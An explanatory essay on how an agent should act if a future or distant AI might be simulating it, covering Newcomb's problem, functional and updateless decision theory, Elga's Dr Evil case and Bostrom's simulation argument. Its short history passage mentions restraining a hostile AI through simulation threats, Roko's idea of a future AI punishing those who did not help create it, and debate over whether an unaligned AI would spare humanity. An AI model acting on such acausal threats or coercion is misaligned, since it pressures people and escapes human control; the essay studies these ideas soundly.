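# How to act when a distant or future AI might be simulating you

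## What does it mean to reason about an AI that may be simulating you?

A person or an AI may suspect that a more powerful AI is simulating them and will reward or punish what they do. The more powerful AI might not exist for a few centuries, or might be too far away for any signal from it to arrive. Whether this suspicion should change how they act is a question in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals.

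Suppose Ruth has $1,000 to spare and is deciding whether to give it to a hospital. It occurs to her that an AI in the distant future might reconstruct some people of her time in software, including Ruth, and reward the generous ones. If so, at least one of the people who believe they are Ruth in 2026 is a program running on a machine built long after 2026. A future AI could be running her now, in the sense that "now" is the moment the copy believes it is living through. Her kitchen calendar shows 2026 either way. If she would otherwise have kept the money, does this possibility give her a reason to donate it?

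A simulation of Ruth, as the term is used here, is a computation detailed enough that the person inside it has the same evidence as the original and reasons the same way. A video-game character that only looks like her is not a simulation in this sense. The simulator is whoever runs the computation, which could be an AI, a civilisation or one person with enough computing power. The unsimulated world is the physical one, where Ruth is not a program that someone is running.

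### The four premises

For the suspicion to bear on what Ruth does, four things have to hold:

1. A simulator exists, now or later, and runs a copy of her.
2. The copy cannot tell that it is a copy.
3. The simulator responds to the act, so that what the copy does changes what the copy gets.
4. Ruth can guess which act the simulator wants.

Whether a simulator exists depends partly on motive. Rolf Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists ways his scheme for deterring dangerous AIs with simulations could fail, including two that more computing power would not fix. Nobody might bother to run the simulations, even if they took few resources, or running them might break ethical rules about creating intelligent beings.

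It matters that the copy doesn't know it is a copy. If copies could find some flaw in their surroundings, Ruth could look for one, find none, conclude that she was the original, and keep her money.

Many possible simulators wouldn't care what Ruth does with $1,000. A historian, for example, might simulate her only to learn how people lived in the 2020s. So a person can be quite confident that she is in a simulation and still have no reason to behave differently. This is easy to miss because people tend to assume that a simulator is judging them. Even if Ruth's simulator is judging her, she is only guessing that it likes generosity. She has to infer its preferences from what sort of simulator would bother to simulate her, and it could instead reward thrift, honesty or skill at chess.

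### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which William Newcomb invented and Robert Nozick first analysed in print, is the standard test case for how an agent should choose when another agent has modelled it. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do, put the million in the opaque box only if she expected one-boxing, and left. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), she has been right 99% of the time.

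| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the boxes, and whatever they contain, taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one, so a CDT agent two-boxes. The predictor foresaw this, so she typically gets $1,000.

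Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. An agent who learned that it had one-boxed would expect $990,000 on average, from a 99% chance of a full box. An agent who learned that it had two-boxed would expect $11,000, from the sure $1,000 plus a 1% chance of the million. An EDT agent therefore one-boxes, and with these payoffs it would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

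EDT has trouble with the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent who would enjoy smoking abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to remove it. A CDT agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a rule under which an agent one-boxes *and* smokes, so they proposed functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output that leads to the best outcome wherever that function is computed. A good predictor has an accurate model of this function, so her choice also determines the model's output, and she one-boxes. The lesion contains no such model, so she smokes.

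Updateless decision theory (UDT) is an older, related idea. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai imagined an AI that knows its own source code and sees the world as a program (or a set of possible programs) that calls that code as a subroutine. The AI finds all the places where the world calls it with a given input, and chooses the output that gives the best overall result. The theory is called "updateless" because the AI keeps considering possibilities that its observations seem to have ruled out.

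One of Dai's examples shows the difference this makes. An AI starts with $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the AI $10,000 if the AI would have handed over the money on heads. An agent that has seen heads has nothing to gain by paying. But the policy of paying leaves the AI with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while the policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. A UDT agent therefore pays. FDT and UDT differ in detail, but for questions about simulators we can usually treat both as rules for choosing the best output or policy for one's decision procedure wherever it runs.

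Philosophers still disagree about this. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one. Defenders of two-boxing usually argue that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, and that one can invent a predictor to reward any silly rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards the choice regardless of how the agent arrived at it, so a rational agent who wants the million need only be predictably willing to leave the $1,000 behind. The critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory* considers a variant in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see exactly what she would be leaving behind. It concludes that two-boxing is rational in this variant, even though nearly all the one-boxers end up richer. The two sides disagree about whether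 rationality means choosing well in one's current situation or being the kind of agent who does well, and comparing payoffs can't settle that.

### "Acausal", and two routes from the suspicion to an act

Reasoning is acausal when one agent's choice bears on another's through prediction or similarity, without either agent affecting the other. One-boxing for FDT's reasons is an example. LessWrong's reference entry *Acausal Trade* applies the word to exchanges in which two agents who are out of contact serve each other's goals because each predicts that the other does the same. They may be out of contact because one exists in the other's future. Neither needs direct evidence that the other exists, only an estimate of the chance.

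Ruth's suspicion can matter even if she doesn't use acausal reasoning. She could reason from the suspicion to an act in two quite different ways, and people often switch between them without noticing.

One argument begins with "I may be the copy". Ruth can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, the simulator is watching, and her act has an ordinary causal effect on it. A strict adherent of causal decision theory (CDT) can accept every step. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works this through for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor makes the prediction by simulating the agent, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to being the simulation. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box and is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing. If she isn't, one-boxing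 costs her $1,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, which is $499,500. So a CDT agent one-boxes because of her beliefs about who she is, without any change to the theory.

The other begins with the premise "my choice settles what any model of me does". Even if Ruth is certain that she is not a simulation, any accurate model of her reasons as she does and reaches the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, both must show 7336. Likewise, Ruth cannot coherently imagine giving the money while every accurate model of her keeps it.

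Cooper and colleagues note that an agent who may be the copy can influence either her physical choice or the prediction, but not both, since she is either the physical agent or the copy, whereas an agent who thinks of herself as determining the output of a function influences both at once.

The routes also lean on different premises. The thought "I may be the copy" requires a simulation good enough that the copy can't find out. For the calculator argument almost any reliable model will do, including a set of notes on scratch paper, and nobody needs to be inside it. (The line is not perfectly sharp. Cooper and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent should identify with anything that is certain to act exactly as she does, even if it is only a prediction in someone's mind. Most people will find it harder to suspect that they are a page of notes.)

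Ruth's reason to act also depends on whom the reward benefits. If she may be the copy, self-interest is enough, because whichever Ruth she is, whatever she gives up and whatever reward she earns are her own. If she is sure that she is the original, the reward goes to a copy she will never meet, and the calculator argument gives her a reason to act only if she cares about that copy or about some cause the simulator would advance. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the original gets the million, and a simulated agent who one-boxes benefits someone outside the simulation. An AI whose goal is to have as much as possible of something, wherever it is, has a reason to act whether or not it thinks it may be the copy, but a selfish person who is sure she is the original may not.

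### How probable must the rewarder be?

On the first route, with "I may be the copy", the arithmetic is short. Let giving cost Ruth 1 unit if she is unsimulated, and let it bring her a net 10 units if she is in a simulation whose simulator rewards giving. Write *p* for her credence that she is in such a simulation. Complying has an expected gain of 10*p* and an expected cost of 1 × (1 − *p*), so she should comply when

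10*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/11, or about 9.1%.

With a loss *c* and a net gain *g* in place of 1 and 10, the condition becomes *p* > *c*/(*c* + *g*), the threshold rule. For Newcomb's problem, with *c* = $1,000 and *g* = $1,000,000, the threshold is 1 in 1,001, so it hardly matters whether the agent's credence is 0.5 or 0.05. The ratio of 1 to 10 comes from *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024), in which an AI would give up one planet if unsimulated and receive ten if simulated.

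*p* is the probability of being in a simulation whose simulator rewards the act, not the probability of being in a simulation at all. Simulators who ignore the act belong on the other side of the inequality, because complying then means giving something up for no reward, just as it does outside a simulation. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that she is being simulated, a one in three chance that, if so, the simulator rewards anything at all, and a one in two chance that, if it does, it rewards generosity rather than something she hasn't thought of. Multiplying these gives a *p* of 5%, so complying has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.95, a loss of 0.45 units.

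Simulators that prefer the opposite weaken the case for giving even more. Let *q* be Ruth's credence that she is in a simulation where giving leaves her 10 units worse off than keeping the money. Giving is then worthwhile only if 10*p* > 10*q* + (1 − *p* − *q*), or *p* > (1 + 9*q*)/11. With *q* at 5%, the threshold rises from 9.1% to about 13.2%. If *p* and *q* are equal, the expected gains and losses from the simulators cancel and only the cost of giving is left, so giving isn't worthwhile at any value of *p*.

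The calculation is different for an agent on the calculator route. She is sure that she is unsimulated, so she is certain to lose the 1 unit if she complies. Let *r* be the probability that a rewarding simulator exists and runs one copy of her, and suppose that she values the copy's 10 units as much as her own. She complies when 10*r* > 1, so when *r* > 1/10.

The thresholds 1/11 and 1/10 apply to different quantities, *p* and *r*, and how these relate depends on a dispute about how to count oneself. If an agent spreads her credence over all the copies there might be, in proportion to how likely each is to exist (philosophers call this "thirding"), then *p* = *r*/(1 + *r*), and *p* > 1/11 is the same condition as *r* > 1/10. If she instead keeps her credence in the simulator's existence at *r* and then splits it evenly between herself and the copy ("halfing"), then *p* = *r*/2, and the threshold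 becomes *r* > 2/11. The agreement under thirding is an instance of a result by Piccione and Rubinstein, from which Cooper and colleagues start. When the only links between an agent and her surroundings run through exact copies, the policy she would have wanted to commit to in advance is always compatible with CDT plus thirding.

### A short history

Nozick published his analysis of Newcomb's problem in 1969. In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that we should take seriously the possibility that people like us are living in a simulation. A year later, Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* argued that someone who learns he has a perfect duplicate should think it equally likely that he is the duplicate or the original. Rolf Nelson combined these ideas in 2007 on the SL4 message board, proposing that humans could restrain a hostile AI by giving it reason to think it might be in a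 simulation. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko applied the idea to people, suggesting that a future AI might punish those who had foreseen it and failed to help bring it about. Nate Soares argued in 2022 that no appeal to simulations or decision theory would induce an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, to spare humanity. David Matolcsi replied in 2024 that a civilisation that had built a friendly AI would have the resources to make an unaligned AI a worthwhile offer.

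## If copies of you may exist, how likely is it that you are one?

How much Ruth should care about simulators depends on how likely she is to be a copy. We start with a case in which one copy certainly exists, so the only open question is whether Ruth is the original or the copy.

### Dr Evil's duplicate

In Elga's example, Dr Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth. He gets a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never sends false or misleading messages. The Force has built a duplicate of him, "Dup", in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr Evil's, so Dup is reading the letter too. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

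The Force can do nothing to the real Dr Evil, so if he is certain of who he is, he can ignore the letter. Elga argues that he can't be certain. Dr Evil remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but Dup seems to remember the same childhood, so he can't use the memory to tell which of them he is. He should think he is just as likely to be Dup as Dr Evil. Since his plans aren't worth the risk of torture, he should surrender.

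Elga uses the case of O'Leary to answer the objection that people should trust their memories. O'Leary is spending the night in the trunk of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking. Normally that would be good evidence that there wasn't one, but he would remember none at 2:00 either, so he can't tell whether it is 1:00 or 2:00. Dr Evil is in the same position. He can trust his memories as a record of what happened to Dr Evil, but his duplicate has the same memories, so they aren't evidence that he is Dr Evil.

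To state the general principle, Elga uses the idea of a centred world, which is a complete possible world with one person and one time marked in it. Two centred worlds are similar if they meet two conditions:

- they belong to the same possible world, so they differ at most in who and when is marked;
- the marked people, at the marked times, are in states that they couldn't tell apart from the inside.

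His principle of indifference is then "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence."

Without the same-world condition, you would have to give equal credence to the world as you believe it to be and to a world in which you are a brain in a vat with the same experiences, which Elga calls absurd. He contrasts this with Hartry Field's story about a maintenance man who is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that they are all receiving input from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". The man has reason to wonder whether he is one of the brains, because they are in his own world and some of them may be in his own state of mind. Ruth only suspects that copies of her exist, and she can't use Elga's principle to decide how seriously to take that suspicion.

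### The coin and the coma

An even split may seem too obvious to need a proof, but Elga offers one. Researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, and in the morning Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Now add a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it during the night, and it has no effect on anything. Whoever wakes should accept three premises:

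1. His credence in heads is 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads would still be 10%, because the toss had no bearing on who he is.
3. If he learned that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads would still be 10%.

By premise 2, "tails and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al". By premise 3, "tails and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and premise 1 fixes the rest:

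| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

Each column adds up to 50%. Since the coin made no difference, he should also split his credence evenly when there is no coin.

Elga recognises that premise 3 is the controversial one, and he defends it with a variant. If the coin lands heads, the researchers let Al wake and put the duplicate in a coma. If it lands tails, they let the duplicate wake and put Al in a coma. Whoever wakes knows the either-or statement in premise 3 and nothing more about the toss. Elga argues that this person's credence in heads should stay at 10%, because he knew all along that someone would wake up feeling exactly like this, whichever way the coin landed. If he trusted his memories instead, he would conclude that he was Al and that the coin had landed heads, but the duplicate would conclude the same thing after tails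 and be wrong.

### Does the proof work?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that this defence is circular. Al went to sleep knowing who he was and woke up not knowing, so he has lost some information. He has also learned that his identity now depends on the toss. How far this should shift his credence in heads depends on how confident he was of being Al before he took the coma into account. Call that confidence *a*. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads should now be

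0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

If *a* is 0.5, this comes to 10%, as premise 3 requires. If *a* is 0.9, it comes to 50%. Only 0.5 gives 10%, so the premise holds only for someone who already splits his credence evenly, which is what the proof was meant to establish. Al can therefore start at 0.9 without contradicting himself.

Azhar and colleagues still think an even split is a reasonable default when nothing favours either possibility, and they agree that Dr Evil should surrender. Elga replied by email that one can adopt premise 3 without the defence if the premise is plausible on its own. He finds it plausible on its own, but they don't.

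I think the case for Elga's side is stronger than that. Suppose the researchers run the coma experiment on 100 people. About 10 of the tosses land heads and 90 land tails, and exactly one person wakes each time. If every waker has a credence of 50% in heads, that is far too high for the group as a whole, whereas 10% matches what happened. An individual Al can still insist that he is one of the ten who woke after heads, but the other ninety insist the same thing on the same evidence. So premise 3 makes sense as a policy for anyone who might wake, although no one is logically required to adopt it.

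Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, objects instead that Elga's argument relies on the mistake people make in the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets her switch. Switching wins two times out of three, because the host had to avoid the car when he chose which door to open. Many people miss this and reason that, with two doors left, the odds are even and she may as well stay. According to *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* (2010), the general lesson is to update on the fact that you learned one thing when you might have learned another, and not just on what you learned.

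To apply this lesson to Al, we must ask how likely he was to find himself awake. Given heads, he is awake only if he is Al, which has probability *a*. Given tails, he is awake only if he is the duplicate, which has probability 1 − *a*. Being awake is therefore evidence about the coin unless *a* is 0.5. Spelled out this way, the Monty Hall charge leads back to the circularity objection, and Elga can give the same reply.

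### Is an even split too precise?

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, doubts that Dr Evil should have any exact credence about whether he is Dr Evil or Dup. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same precise probability. Nobody has comparable grounds for a precise probability about the price of copper in twenty years. Weatherson thinks "Am I Dr Evil or Dup?" resembles the question about copper. Elga's principle derives a precise probability from ignorance and uses it to guide action, and Weatherson doesn't see how ignorance could supply that probability.

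He agrees that the two possibilities deserve equal treatment. But an agent can treat them equally by giving each the same range of credence, such as 0.2 to 0.8, rather than exactly 0.5.

This also gives him an answer to the coma argument. Suppose Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to bet on. Jane knows this, so she gives each number a probability of 1/6. Then she hears that Mack has won, which means the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won the race. Jane knows nothing about horses, so she should be as unsure about the die as she is about the race. Similarly, when Al wakes, the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. His credence in heads can become a range even though he has no reason to raise or lower it.

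Weatherson also shows that indifference causes problems when there are infinitely many duplicates. Suppose Dr Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of Morgan and gives each one a serial number that she can't see. If Morgan gives every number the same credence, that credence has to be zero. But she is certain to have *some* number, and infinitely many zeros don't add up to one. She must give up either indifference or the standard rule that the probabilities of separate possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true, even when the list is infinite. Weatherson would give up indifference. In another of his examples, a similar problem arises when infinitely many duplicates are possible, even though the probability that they exist is zero.

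For Dr Evil himself it may not matter who is right, since a 20% risk of torture is probably enough to make him surrender. The difference is larger when there are many copies. Weatherson's requirement of equal treatment is weak enough that someone with a million duplicates could have a range running from 0 to 1 for being the original. It's hard to believe that the million duplicates should make so little difference. A more moderate view is that a large majority of copies should make an agent think she is probably a copy, even if it doesn't fix her credence to the decimal point. (How to choose when one's credence is a range is a separate problem.)

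Once the number of copies matters, though, people can manipulate it. Elga points out that Dr Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats beforehand, each in the same state of mind as him and each set to be tortured if it ever surrendered. With 300 of these brains, he would have only a 1 in 302 chance of being Dup and an over 99% chance of being one of the brains, so he shouldn't surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could respond with thousands of duplicates of its own, Dr Evil with millions, and so on. Elga says he is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on this kind of "brain race".

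### Bostrom's fraction

Nobody has sent Ruth a letter. To estimate how many copies of people like her there might be, she could turn to Nick Bostrom's simulation argument of 2003. Bostrom considers *ancestor simulations*, in which an advanced civilisation simulates the whole mental history of its forebears. He calculates what fraction of all people with experiences like ours are in one. Let

- *m* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that survive to technological maturity,
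- *w* be the fraction of mature civilisations that want to run ancestor simulations, and
- *n* be the average number of simulations that these civilisations run.

For every real history there are then *mwn* simulated ones on average, so the simulated fraction is

*mwn* / (*mwn* + 1).

Suppose that 10% of civilisations reach maturity, 1% of those want to run ancestor simulations, and each of these runs a million. Then *mwn* is 1,000, and 99.9% of people with experiences like ours are in simulations. Bostrom thinks that *n* could be far larger than a million. On his estimate, a single computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind with less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. (The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations had about as many people in their early history as those that don't. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki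 published a correction in 2011 to deal with this.)

Because *n* could be so large, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our stage reach technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisations want to run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours are in simulations.

He doesn't claim that the third is true. He seems at first to have given it a credence of roughly one in three, though more recently he has declined to name a figure. The philosopher David Chalmers puts his credence that he is in a simulation above 25%, after allowing for things that might prevent it, such as simulated people not being conscious.

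One could resist a high figure by arguing that *w* is tiny. The AI forecaster Katja Grace doubts that future resources would go to deceived minds. A civilisation might run trillions of minds that know they live in a computer, but these wouldn't count, because Ruth can tell that she isn't one of them. But *w* has to be very small to make much difference. If *m* is 10% and *n* is a million, half of all people with experiences like ours are in simulations even if only 1 in 100,000 mature civilisations wants to run them.

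### 0.3% or 75%?

Bostrom's formula gives the fraction of people who are simulated in a particular world, but Ruth doesn't know which world she is in. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 0.3% chance that 1,000 simulated histories like ours exist alongside one real history, and a 99.7% chance that there is only the real one. Each history contains one Ruth. How confident should she be that she is in a simulation?

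One answer is about 0.3%. Ruth keeps her original credence in each world and divides it evenly among the Ruths who live there. Her credence in the world with simulations is 0.3%, and 1,000 of the 1,001 Ruths there are simulated, so her credence that she is simulated is 0.3% × 1,000/1,001.

The other answer is 75%. Here she gives each possible Ruth the full credence of the world she lives in, and then scales the total back to 100%:

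| World | Prior credence | Weight of the real Ruth | Weight of the simulated Ruths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulations | 99.7% | 0.997 | 0 |
| 1,000 simulated histories | 0.3% | 0.003 | 1,000 × 0.003 = 3 |

The real Ruths have a total weight of 1 and the simulated ones a total weight of 3, so the chance that she is simulated is 3 out of 4.

The two answers come from two rules that Bostrom named. Under the **self-sampling assumption** (SSA), an observer should reason as if she were drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist in her reference class, the group she counts herself as belonging to. Here that group is people living through histories like ours. The draw would pick someone in such a history whichever world is real, so Ruth learns nothing about which world it is, and her answer is 0.3%. Under the **self-indication assumption** (SIA), an observer should treat her own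 existence as evidence that many observers exist. A world with 1,001 people who might be Ruth therefore gets 1,001 times the weight it would get with one, and her answer is 75%.

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, discussed a smaller version of the same puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Self-sampling gives 1/2, which is the "halfing" of the previous section, and self-indication gives 1/3, or "thirding", the answer Elga defended. One argument for 1/3 is that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of her wakings would follow heads.

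Both rules have awkward consequences. Bostrom objects to SIA with the story of the presumptuous philosopher. In the story, physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories of the universe that fit the evidence equally well. One theory implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists that they don't need the experiment, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times as likely to be true. Few people think that she could know this by reasoning alone.

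With SSA, Ruth's credence that she is simulated depends on whom she includes in her reference class. Suppose that in either world there will also be many later people who know that they don't live in our era, 99 times as many as there are people in her position in one history like ours. If Ruth includes them, people in her position make up 1% of the class in the world without simulations and 91% in the world with them. Finding herself in this position is then evidence for the world with simulations, and her credence rises from 0.3% to about 21%. A broad class like this also leads to the doomsday argument, according to which living so early in history is evidence that there won't be many people after us.

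The choice between the rules can decide what Ruth does with her $1,000. In the previous section, giving was worthwhile if her credence in a simulator who rewards generosity was above 9.1%. Suppose that one in six simulators rewards generosity and the rest ignore it. Under SIA, her credence is a sixth of 75%, or 12.5%, so she should give. Under SSA with the narrow class, her credence is 0.05%, so she should keep the money. Two people who agree about every physical fact and every simulator's motives could therefore still disagree about whether she should give, if they use different rules.

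### Can Ruth's evidence tell her the ratio?

The 0.3% was made up for the example. A real estimate needs evidence about computers, physics and the likely course of history, and it isn't clear that such evidence is any use. Jonathan Birch objected in 2013 that the simulation argument relies on selective scepticism. Its defenders use observations of computing power to conclude that simulations are common, but tell us to distrust observations that seem to show we live in the unsimulated world. If we are in a simulation, the computers we observe are part of it, and the machine that runs it may be quite different. Anthony Brueckner made a simpler objection in 2008, that the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is inscrutable, so we can't say how probable it is that the ratio is high.

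Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, tries to avoid both objections by changing the premise. The usual argument requires us to be confident that the *actual* ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is high. Thomas asks only what ratio we should *expect* if we assume that we are unsimulated. On that assumption, our evidence about computers is about computers in the unsimulated world, so using it is not selective. An expected ratio can also be high even if the actual ratio is probably zero.

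Thomas gives an example. Assume that you are unsimulated. On that assumption, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like you, and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Now drop the assumption and compare three possibilities:

- You are unsimulated and there are no simulations. This is nine times as likely as being unsimulated in a world with simulations.
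- You are unsimulated and there are simulations. Call the weight of this possibility 1.
- You are simulated. In a world with 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one, this is 100 times as likely as being unsimulated, so its weight is 100.

The weights are 9, 1 and 100, so you are ten times as likely to be simulated as unsimulated. Thomas proves that, in general, if you know only that you belong to the reference class, the odds that you are simulated are at least the expected ratio.

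If Ruth gives the 1,000 simulated histories a 0.3% chance *on the assumption that she is unsimulated*, the expected ratio is 0.003 × 1,000 = 3, so the odds that she is simulated are 3 to 1 and her credence is 75%. This matches SIA's answer, although Thomas never mentions SIA in deriving it. But if Ruth prefers SSA, she can accept his proof and still answer 0.3%, because for her 0.3% was the chance before she assumed anything about herself. In a world with 1,000 simulated Ruths and one real one, she would almost certainly be simulated, so learning that she was real would be strong evidence against that world. Its probability would fall to about 3 in a million, which would make the expected ratio 0.003 and the odds that she is simulated 0.003 to 1, or about 0.3%.

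A lot depends on which of these probabilities our evidence about the future supports. Thomas thinks it supports the one that assumes we are unsimulated. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objected that an earlier version of the argument applies the lesson of the simulation argument at one step but not at the next. If people in worlds full of simulations are nearly always simulated, then someone who assumes that she is unsimulated should doubt that she is in such a world. A supporter of SIA can reply that such worlds also contain more people who might be her, and that the two effects cancel out. Without SIA or something like it, the high expected ratio needs a separate defence.

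Thomas himself points out that the choice of reference class is another difficulty. His argument needs a class broad enough that the expected ratio of simulated to non-simulated people in it is high, but narrow enough that we know little else that is relevant about ourselves. He provisionally uses people living on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. A class limited to people with exactly our evidence may contain no simulated people, while one that includes most people who have ever lived leaves out a great deal that we know about ourselves.

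The hardest case concerns the size of the universe. We ordinarily think we know that the universe is over 10 billion years old and that vast stretches of it were lifeless for much of that time. Simulating a small inhabited region and making the rest look vast would take less computation than simulating all of it. So if the real size and age of the universe are part of our evidence, they count in favour of our being unsimulated. Thomas tentatively suggests that our evidence may include only how the universe appears, or that the high expected ratio may prevent us from knowing that the appearance is accurate. He also notes that an extremely high expected ratio could outweigh a good deal of evidence that we are unsimulated.

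### Would a copy have the same kitchen?

Carlsmith raises a more basic problem, which he uses to separate two types of simulation argument. In one type, we start with the ordinary story about the world, add many future simulations, and conclude that we can't tell where in the story we are. Suppose Ruth tries this. She imagines a real woman in 2026 with a particular chipped mug and 43 particular books on her shelf. Then she imagines thousands of simulations, run centuries later by people who know roughly what a 2026 kitchen looked like but have no record of hers. None of the simulated women has that mug and those books. When Ruth sees the mug and the books in front of her, she can tell that she is the real woman in the story.

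This seems like a trick, and Carlsmith doesn't think a mug really proves anything. But he argues that defenders of the simulation argument have trouble explaining why it doesn't. They would accept the same reasoning if all the future simulations were of squid-like people with tentacles, since Ruth can see that she has hands and so can rule out being one of them. Her mug seems to be the same kind of evidence, only less dramatic. To avoid this conclusion, a defender has to say that Ruth's hands are evidence about where she is but her mug isn't, and it's hard to find a principle that separates the two.

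In the other type of argument, which Carlsmith prefers and credits largely to Grace, Ruth considers other stories that have the same structure as her original one and contain her exact observations, rather than looking for herself among the simulations in the original. In one story, the woman with Ruth's mug is real and her descendants simulate people with different mugs. In another, the real woman has a different mug, and the woman with Ruth's mug is one of the simulations. Before Ruth looked round her kitchen, she had no reason to think this mug would belong to the real woman. There are many more stories of the second kind, because there are many more simulated women than real ones. If she gives each story similar prior credence, she should think she is probably simulated.

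This version depends on Ruth's priors, though it doesn't require her to ignore anything she can see. She has to decide which alternative stories are similar enough to her original one to deserve about the same credence, and nobody has a settled way of doing that. If she is generous about what counts as similar, a far-fetched story could dominate her beliefs simply because it contains an enormous number of simulations. Carlsmith is wary of the argument for this reason, though he thinks it is the better of the two.

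## Can a choice matter to an agent it cannot affect?

If Ruth learned for certain that she is not a copy, any reason she still had to please a distant simulator would have to come from the calculator argument, which says that her choice settles what any accurate model of her does. Joe Carlsmith's example of two identical machines is a good test of that idea because it involves no predictors or prizes.

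### Two machines in step

An AI runs on a deterministic computer, so the same program with the same inputs always gives the same output. The AI wants money for itself and doesn't care about copies of itself. The authorities copy it exactly, put the copy far away, and give both machines identical inputs: a simulated room with a whiteboard and some markers. Each machine can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

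A CDT agent takes the $1,000. No signal can reach the copy before it chooses, and whatever it chooses, taking the money leaves the agent $1,000 better off. The copy reasons the same way, so each ends up with $1,000 when each could have had $1 million.

Carlsmith thinks a CDT agent plainly makes a mistake here by giving weight to an impossible outcome, "I take the money and my copy sends me a million." Whatever the AI writes on its whiteboard also appears on its copy's whiteboard, and it would fail to make the two differ even if someone offered it ten million dollars. Suppose the AI begins 99% sure that its copy will take the money. Using CDT, it values taking at $1,000 plus 1% of a million, or $11,000, and sending at 1% of a million, or $10,000. But if it sends, it will receive a million as long as both machines work, so it should expect far more than $10,000 from sending.

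A defender of CDT can answer that sending would only be good news about the copy, and that the AI shouldn't pay $1,000 for news. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers say that Newcomb's predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, but they can't say that here, because nobody has arranged to reward anyone.

The copying doesn't have to be perfect. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so an EDT agent sends the million as long as the copy is more than 50.05% likely to make the same choice. Because such a weak link is enough, the same reasoning might also apply to agents who are not copies.

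### What do the machines share?

Carlsmith describes the AI as controlling its copy and finds this close to magic. Nate Soares replied that the puzzle comes from using "you" to mean a single body. He argues that if two exact copies have seen exactly the same things, there is no further fact about which of them is you, so it's no surprise that both bodies move when you act.

He added that the dilemma requires far less than an exact copy. The machines must be identical for their doodles to match, but they only need to share a procedure for choosing about the million dollars to make the same choice there. Soares imagines a predictor called Omicron who has no idea what you would draw on a whiteboard but can easily tell whether you would one-box.

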